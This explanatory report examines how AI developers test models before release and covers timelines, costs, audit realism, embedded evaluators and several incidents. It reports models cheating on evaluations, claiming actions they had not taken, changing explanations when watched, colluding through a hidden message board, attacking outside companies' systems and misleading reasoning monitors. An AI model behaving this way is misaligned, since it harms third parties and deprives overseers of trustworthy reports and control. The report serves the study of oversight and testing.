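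| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, whereas people became only slightly more careful. Claude Opus 5 responded even more strongly to risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time when it was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to people's, but a rival's last choice, which was by far the best predictor of what people did next, predicted very little about what GPT-5.4-nano did.

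People also varied much more than any one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted similar sequences of play into 11 groups. People's sequences appeared in all 11, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. With 340 people and only 60 players per model, people would have covered more groups anyway, but sample size alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

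It is doubtful whether all the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well a smaller model understood it, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those about how a round changed the state of the race and 17% of those about expected earnings. A model can therefore give sensible-looking answers without having worked out what it could gain or lose.

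Changing the prompt's short description of the company's executive from the most cautious version to the most risk-seeking one raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This can't be compared directly with the null result for people, because an instruction is different from a person's own attitude to risk. But it means whoever writes the prompt can largely decide how careful the model will be.

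### Asking a model whether to rush

Developers may ask their own models for advice on when to release. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short stories, which GPT-5.1 wrote from a database of AI risks. In each story, two parties must each choose an action, and the model recommends one.

In one scenario, a chief machine-learning officer is about to launch a system that will manage power grids, logistics and financial routing. A rival will release a similar system within weeks. The officer can delay to finish the alignment work or rush to release with known gaps. If both companies delay, they will probably split the market. If only one delays, it loses nearly all the business. If both rush, both end up worse off than if both had delayed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one facing the two developers waiting for a better test in the earlier example.

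The benchmark has 490 stories of this type, on subjects that also include autonomous weapons and clinical trials. Cobben and colleagues had each model choose for both sides in every story. On average, the models chose the cooperative action for both sides in 47% of the stories. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 98%, GPT-5.2 in 59%, Gemini 3 Pro in 9% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. These are older models, and the rates cover all 490 stories, not only those about rushed releases. Cobben and colleagues didn't have people make the same choices, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would give more or less cautious advice than a human executive.

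The advice depended heavily on how the researchers presented the choice. When they removed the story and showed only the payoffs, the rate at which Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated on both sides fell from 98% to zero. Keeping the story but adding the payoffs had a smaller effect. Across the prisoner's dilemmas and another type of conflict, it lowered the rate of socially best outcomes by about 11 percentage points on average, though some models barely changed. A company that gives a model a table of expected profits might therefore get less cautious advice than one that describes the same decision in words.

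A cautious adviser also can't make a rival act cautiously. When Cobben and colleagues combined the answers of different models, the rate of joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemmas fell by 13 points on average, and by 44 points for Claude 4.5 Opus.

They then tried several remedies on six of the models. Across all types of story, telling a model that a trusted mediator recommended the cooperative action raised the rate of socially best outcomes by 31 points. Much of that gain may come from the model simply doing what the mediator recommends. Promises from the other side sometimes made outcomes worse. In games of chicken, where each side wants the other to give way and disaster follows if neither does, telling the models that the other side intended to give way raised the rate of disasters from 6% to 26%. Telling them that a contract bound the other side to give way raised it to 38%. A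 rival's promise to wait could similarly encourage a developer to go ahead, if the developer mainly fears that both will release at once.

*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tests business judgement more broadly. Five models, most of them small, acted as chief executives in 13 scenarios about moving resources between parts of a company. They were best at producing workable plans and worst at judging how bold to be, a skill that makes up much of what a release decision requires.

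If several developers take advice from the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes. That would weaken the unilateralist's curse by lowering the chance that at least one of them misjudges a harmful release. But when the model's advice about such a release was wrong, all of them would release.

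## Records of the time, money and access given to testing

Unlike the players in the race experiment, real developers can buy tests. System cards, evaluators' reports and company surveys record some of the time, money and access that developers give to testing.

### How long outside testers get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected public statements about how long outsiders could test a model before its release. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so some entries may be wrong. These are most of them:

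| Model | Release | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Not stated; recruiting began about 7 months before |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Several groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months (inferred) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
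| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
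| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on biological risks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also gives a figure of less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For o3 and o4-mini, the shorter figure is from OpenAI's system card and the longer one is from METR's report.

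These windows are short, but they haven't shrunk steadily. METR had six days with o1-preview and three weeks with GPT-5 eleven months later. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks. Among the recent models, only GPT-5 comes close, because METR first got access to it four weeks before release, though it may not have kept that access until release.

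A testing window can be too short to produce any result. Apollo Research first received a version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers days to evaluate its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, one tester called the change reckless, and some researchers inside OpenAI said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, through automated tools and tests of nearly final models.

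The contrast with GPT-4 is probably overstated. The six months may cover the whole testing campaign, while the days are what one tester got, and miclchen found no record of how long any single tester had GPT-4. METR also had at least 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, which came out the same month. OpenAI's reply is reasonable for tests that already exist, since automation lets a company run more of them in a week. Automation doesn't help much with a problem like Apollo's, where somebody first has to invent the experiment.

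### What the calendar leaves out

A short outside test may follow months of work inside the company, and developers don't publish most of that work. The amount of testing also depends on the number of testers. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had more than 70 experts attack versions of GPT-5 over several weeks. The tests in the table may not be typical, because many other models had outside tests whose length nobody disclosed.

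Testers may also see a different model from the one customers get. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the last safety tests and the release. The summary in the model's documentation didn't mention these changes.

A short window is therefore weak evidence that a developer was careless. It is better evidence of how little an outsider could have found.

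Testers' access affects what they can do in the time they have. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, three developers said they gave outside testers higher usage limits than ordinary customers, but not unlimited use. OpenAI gave some evaluators a version of its model not trained to refuse harmful requests, and let them read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Google DeepMind removed only the safety filters relevant to each tester's field.

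By July 2026, some testers were complaining publicly that they now got days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed both problems to companies giving access voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side". The testers have an interest in getting more time and access, but the survey answers support their complaint about usage limits.

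Even with good access, a test can fail to give a usable result. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

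METR considered none of these figures robust. Relying partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI, it still judged that the model was not far more capable than others. It focused on capability because it thought that current models' limited abilities did more than their alignment to prevent a catastrophe.

### Whether money or time is scarcer

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) is a survey of test prices by a community author, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on standard tasks, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 a run, or about $4,400 a model.

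| Evaluation of one model or agent | Cost |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 programming problems) | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA (tasks for a general assistant) | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench (75 machine-learning competitions) | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench (replicating 20 research papers) | About $9,500 |

One run of a test isn't always enough. On one benchmark, an agent that succeeded in 60% of single attempts succeeded eight times in a row on only 25% of tasks. Repeating the leaderboard's tests eight times would cost about $320,000, or roughly $36,000 a model. Training a leading model costs $50 million to $100 million, according to the same survey, so even the repeated tests would add less than 0.1% to that cost.

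There seems to be no published estimate of what a week's delay costs a leading developer, but the training cost allows a rough guess. A developer that must earn back $50 million within a year needs about $1 million a week after running costs. If a week's delay loses only that week's earnings, it costs more than 25 times as much as the repeated tests. The delay would cost much less if customers waited for the model, and much more if a rival gained a lasting lead. On these figures, a leading developer has more reason to save time than to save money on standard tests.

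Rare faults cost more to detect. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it, which would cost about $5,500 at the leaderboard's average price. If it misbehaves once in a million runs, the tester needs about three million runs, which would cost about $5.5 million. Testers can shrink older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order, but a sample that small can easily miss a rare fault.

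The cost of testing limits outside testers more than developers. According to the Hugging Face survey, universities and government institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for it.

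Developers can relieve some of these constraints. OpenAI gives its outside testers free use of its models for their evaluations, and Google DeepMind pays its testers, though it says that payment never depends on their conclusions. Giving testers more time is harder because, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, a longer evaluation takes up the time of employees who have to oversee it and may interfere with the release schedule.

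### Whether the tests are improving

Automation has made it much easier to look for misalignment. In Petri, a widely used tool, an AI model acting as auditor invents a situation and simulates everyone and everything the tested model deals with, including the results of any commands the tested model runs. Another model then scores the transcript for signs of misalignment. Developers now report such audits in their system cards.

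Models can often tell an audit from real use, which weakens the audit. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, cite a study in which some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits. To measure how realistic the audits were, they showed a model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time.

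They then had the auditor draft several versions of each step and revise them using criticism from a copy of the model under test. This made the audits more realistic, though still far from convincing:

| Model under test | Standard audit chosen as more realistic | Refined audit chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
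| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The percentages may exaggerate the problem, because a model that picks out an audit when asked to compare two transcripts may not notice one while working. Counting only the suspicions that models state would understate the problem. Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran audits of programming agents inside the software that developers give to customers. This raised the share from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

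More realistic audits uncovered different faults. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse openly harmful requests but went along with harm hidden in routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 claimed to have taken actions it had not. But GPT-5.5 looked better in the realistic audits. Its worst earlier scores had come largely from drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, in contrived situations that the new audits did not include.

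The refined audits cost about as much as running an ordinary audit for 235 steps instead of 30. The longer audits found more worrying behaviour but were less realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues think longer audits are the better use of money if the aim is to find as many faults as possible, because current models rarely seem to game the tests. Realism would become more important if they did so more often.

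In June 2026, OpenAI tried another way to make tests realistic by removing private details from earlier conversations and replaying them with a new model in place of the old one. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that OpenAI found this improved its forecasts of misbehaviour, made models less likely to recognise a test and exposed one form of cheating before release. But past conversations can't reveal what people will do with abilities that earlier models lacked.

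Better scores have become harder to interpret. In one of OpenAI's internal tests of models operating a computer, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. But when OpenAI tested Astra's ability to evade oversight, it found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Astra began to detect when it was being watched and changed its explanations to suit the study, though it still had difficulty hiding its reasoning on complex tasks.

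METR had described this problem three months earlier in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches cheating and concealment would probably catch worse. METR wrote that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Astra's better score could reflect either real improvement or better concealment. METR added that a traditional test before release can't distinguish the two, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

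### What companies publish

For the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One area was risk assessment, which includes a company's own tests and the access it gives to others.

| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
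| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The gap between the top three and the rest is large, so competition hasn't pushed every company to the same level. But the grades depend mostly on public documents, and the institute says it can't always distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. Only five of the companies answered its survey. xAI answered in earlier years but didn't this time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The experts also decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

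Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' published policies on the tests and safeguards they require, known as safety frameworks, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so the industry's youth only partly explains the low scores. Most of the companies could promise much more without new science.

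Many of the promises are also too vague to check. Companies write that they "may consider" an important step or will take it "as appropriate", and often don't say who makes the final decision. The scores measure only what a company has written down, which may be more or less than it does. They also don't independently confirm the institute's index, because the institute took the index's indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked.

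Developers have released some models without a safety report. In spring 2025, critics accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of publishing these reports months late or skipping them, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. OpenAI responded by publishing a page of test results, which it promised to update. xAI missed its own deadline for a safety report and later released Grok 4 without a system card, though a missing card doesn't prove that a company ran no tests.

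### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, a few evaluators began working inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first such exercise, which took place in March. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about.

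METR and Redwood Research then sent one researcher each to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Among other things, they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. Since so few people found so much in three weeks, the companies have probably left undone useful checks that would take fairly little effort. However, these exercises tested the systems that catch misbehaviour, not the alignment of the models.

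OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

Later agreements are more open. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced employee-like access for a METR team. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Three of these arrangements have fairly detailed public terms:

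| Evaluator and host | People and time | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October 2026 | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from December 2026 | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about models used only inside the company |

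Apollo's project amounts to two years of one person's work, far more than the earlier exercises. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will examine models during training, testing and internal use, so it won't have to fit its work into the last days before a release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that a capable misaligned model could already do harm at those stages.

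NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's team at Anthropic has access similar to that of the company's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

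In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides on each request for more access. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

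Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She says employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

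The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but notes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An evaluator could find a serious fault and still not learn whether it affected a release. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results influence OpenAI's release decisions.

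## Cases where checks failed or were overruled

Developers rarely publish how test results affected their decisions to release a model or keep testing it. The companies involved wrote the fullest accounts after something had gone wrong, so these accounts are better evidence of what staff did than of why they did it.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot is an early case, and it is still unclear why testing did not prevent its misbehavior. Microsoft opened the chatbot to a limited group of users in February 2023, and within days it had threatened some of them and declared its love for a New York Times reporter. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model and limited each one to five turns, which suggests that its testers had not held enough long conversations. But Microsoft was also in a hurry to challenge Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know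 that Microsoft had made Google "dance". Haste may have caused the gap in testing, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing what the testers tried and whether anyone asked for more time.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

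OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the launch. Automated tests scored the model's skills and personality. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model to judge how it behaved. Finally, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings and usage.

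Automated tests generally looked good and users seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. The company's published rules for its models also discouraged flattery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

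OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call". Its account attributes the decision to the company and names nobody. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

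The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Both the training and the user trial therefore relied on users' approval, which a flattering model is good at winning.

A good trial result may even have been evidence that the update was sycophantic. Suppose, with invented figures, that an update has a 10% chance of being sycophantic, and that trial users like 90% of sycophantic updates but only 60% of balanced ones. If trial users like the update, the chance that it is sycophantic rises to about 14%. Suppose also that expert testers feel something is off about half of sycophantic updates and a tenth of balanced ones. If they feel that about this update too, the chance rises to about 45%.

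A missing test is therefore only part of the explanation, because people noticed something and the company went ahead. Direct competition seems a weak explanation. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it, so waiting a week seems unlikely to have lost it any lead over a rival. Competition for users could have mattered indirectly, by leading OpenAI to trust user approval more than any other measure. Willison (2025), a software developer, likened OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage, which fits the view that this was an ordinary engineering fault. That view describes the training error well, but the launch itself looks more like an honest misjudgement, in which staff gave more weight to numbers than to impressions. An internal message refusing the testers more time would change that assessment.

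OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress, not to block launches.

The quick withdrawal gives some support to the argument for learning from use, because OpenAI could reverse the update for most users within days. But it could not undo anything users had done in the meantime with the model's encouragement, and it had released the update to everyone after a small trial that measured the wrong thing.

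### A test that reached outside companies

The next failure happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it never intended to release. Developers run such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, and relied on an isolated computing environment to keep the models off the internet (OpenAI, 2026).

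Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that during a test, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages through a shared software service. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. The agents also broke into a customer's application on another company's platform.

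OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene, as OpenAI's technical report shows:

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know of the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents using the board during a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
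| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the shared service, which had failed under the load | Staff took it offline, closed the gaps they knew of and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the evaluations and linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach a week late.

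Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"*, by an engineer who spent decades verifying chips and self-driving cars, attributes the months without detection to a missing check. OpenAI's technical report, published later, supports a different explanation. One team saw the board in May and responders saw it in June, so the greater failure was in passing on the warning and acting on it.

OpenAI also had a suitable monitor that it didn't use in these evaluations. It already used AI systems to read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the current version of this monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Turning off safeguards that block hacking makes sense when measuring hacking ability, but a monitor that only alerts staff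 wouldn't have distorted the measurement.

The test was also badly suited to persistent agents. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Some agents had far more computing power to spend on reasoning than customers can buy, and some took more risks the longer they worked on impossible tasks. Someone with time to review the tasks could have removed the impossible ones or given the agents a way to report them.

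Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was in too much of a hurry. The Decoder reports that four people familiar with the company's procedures told Reuters it often ran many evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. The restart two days after staff discovered the takeover also suggests haste. A Harvard economist writing in Business Standard treats the incident as an example of a race in which safety comes second, but offers no evidence about the decisions themselves. Employees who signed the later letter on pacing cited "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, but they were describing the industry, not the staff on call on 27 June.

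Those staff may simply have misjudged what they saw. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so an alert about suspicious activity is less surprising there than elsewhere. The responders in July believed they had closed the gaps, but the agents then found new ones. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, calls the incident a containment failure that familiar security practice could have addressed.

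The published evidence isn't enough to settle this. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the postmortem included essentially none of OpenAI employees' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, but their remit excluded the company's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

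OpenAI paused some training and now requires monitoring of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It says the response has brought significant costs and delays to its research, so not taking these precautions earlier had probably saved it time, though that doesn't show that anyone had weighed the speed against the danger. OpenAI also faced consequences from outside, including a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

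The incident shows that a test can itself harm outsiders, which affects the economics of testing. In the earlier example, a test that caught 60% of misaligned models reduced everyone's combined expected loss by 60. Suppose that running it also has a 1% chance of causing 500 of damage. The expected damage is 5, so the test is still well worth running. Better isolation that cost 1 and reduced the chance to 0.1% would prevent 4.5 of expected damage, but a developer that had to pay for only a tenth of the damage would save just 0.45, so it would not buy the isolation. A developer short of time before a release can also skip such precautions and still truthfully report that it ran the test.

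### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The organisations Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

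All four cases occurred in hacking exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. In the case that most concerns Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Neither company had made sure that the connection was closed, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defence. In April, it had begun a large security effort and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by partners. An ordinary engineering error explains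 the open connection well. Anthropic's staff, unlike OpenAI's, had no warning about it to overrule.

The error doesn't explain why the models attacked real systems. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models had apparently believed everything was simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued their task recklessly. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

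In July, Anthropic had also been reassured when an internal research model stopped once it recognised a real target. When researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and that wanting to disclose the incidents quickly limited its first analysis. However, a slower disclosure would have left the affected organisations uninformed for longer.

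Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real. Anthropic's account also describes a decision in which it prioritized usability over a weak warning.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included early versions of training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The other left them out and also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between past runs. There was also weak evidence that the extra tasks made the model lazier. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it because it expected customers to agree.

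Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake based on imperfect information, and thinks it probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in a fixed test, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the behaviour. Anthropic also trained another version from midway through Mythos 5's training, using more of the alignment tasks. It averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This version had a broader set of tasks than the version Anthropic had rejected, so the rejected one might not have done as well.

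As with GPT-4o, it was easy to see that people liked the model, but the sign of misalignment was faint. More testing can make such a sign clearer. If one version misbehaved in 2% of runs and the other in 3%, a tester would need about 3,800 runs of each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At the average price per run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, that would cost about $14,000. The extra testing would have helped only if it included situations that brought out the fault.

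The choice of Mythos 5 looks like an honest misjudgement, influenced in part by commercial appeal, as has been acknowledged. The evidence of haste is stronger earlier in the process. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than its systems could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms. But the company also froze changes to those tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them and reinstated only those it had fixed. It had earlier discarded three days of training after seeing signs of cheating. These steps show that the company cared about more than speed, though its checks were still too slow for the pace it had set.

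After the incidents, Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners. It now asks partners to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated, confirm that each task is solvable, state clearly what is off limits and monitor the runs live. It also signed an agreement giving METR at least eight weeks to investigate the incidents, with access to employees.

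A model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. OpenAI's new rules rely heavily on monitors that read reasoning, and these may have the same weakness.

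### Telling the explanations apart

Unsafe testing has also happened at an organisation with nothing to sell, so competition for customers can't fully explain it. The UK's AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of a hacking test that it began on 25 July. According to OpenAI, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another developer's models. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access to make the test realistic. METR, a nonprofit, found no evidence in an initial scan that agents had hacked outsiders during its own evaluations. Comparing the two organisations fairly would require knowing how many runs each made and how difficult and well isolated their tasks were.

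Dated internal records would be the best evidence of haste, because they could show whether managers had fixed a launch date before the tests finished, refused requests for more time, or brought a date forward after a rival's announcement. It would also help to know whether the same company tests for longer when its rivals are further behind. If a test was missing, the records could show whether anybody had proposed it and why the company had not built it, which would distinguish an oversight from a decision to reject the test as too slow.

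Honest misjudgement is easier to recognise over many decisions than in one. If staff wrote down their estimate of the chance of a serious fault before each release, outsiders could compare those estimates with the results. A company that gives each of 20 releases a 5% chance of a serious fault should expect about one. Six would suggest that its estimates were too optimistic, possibly because of commercial pressure.

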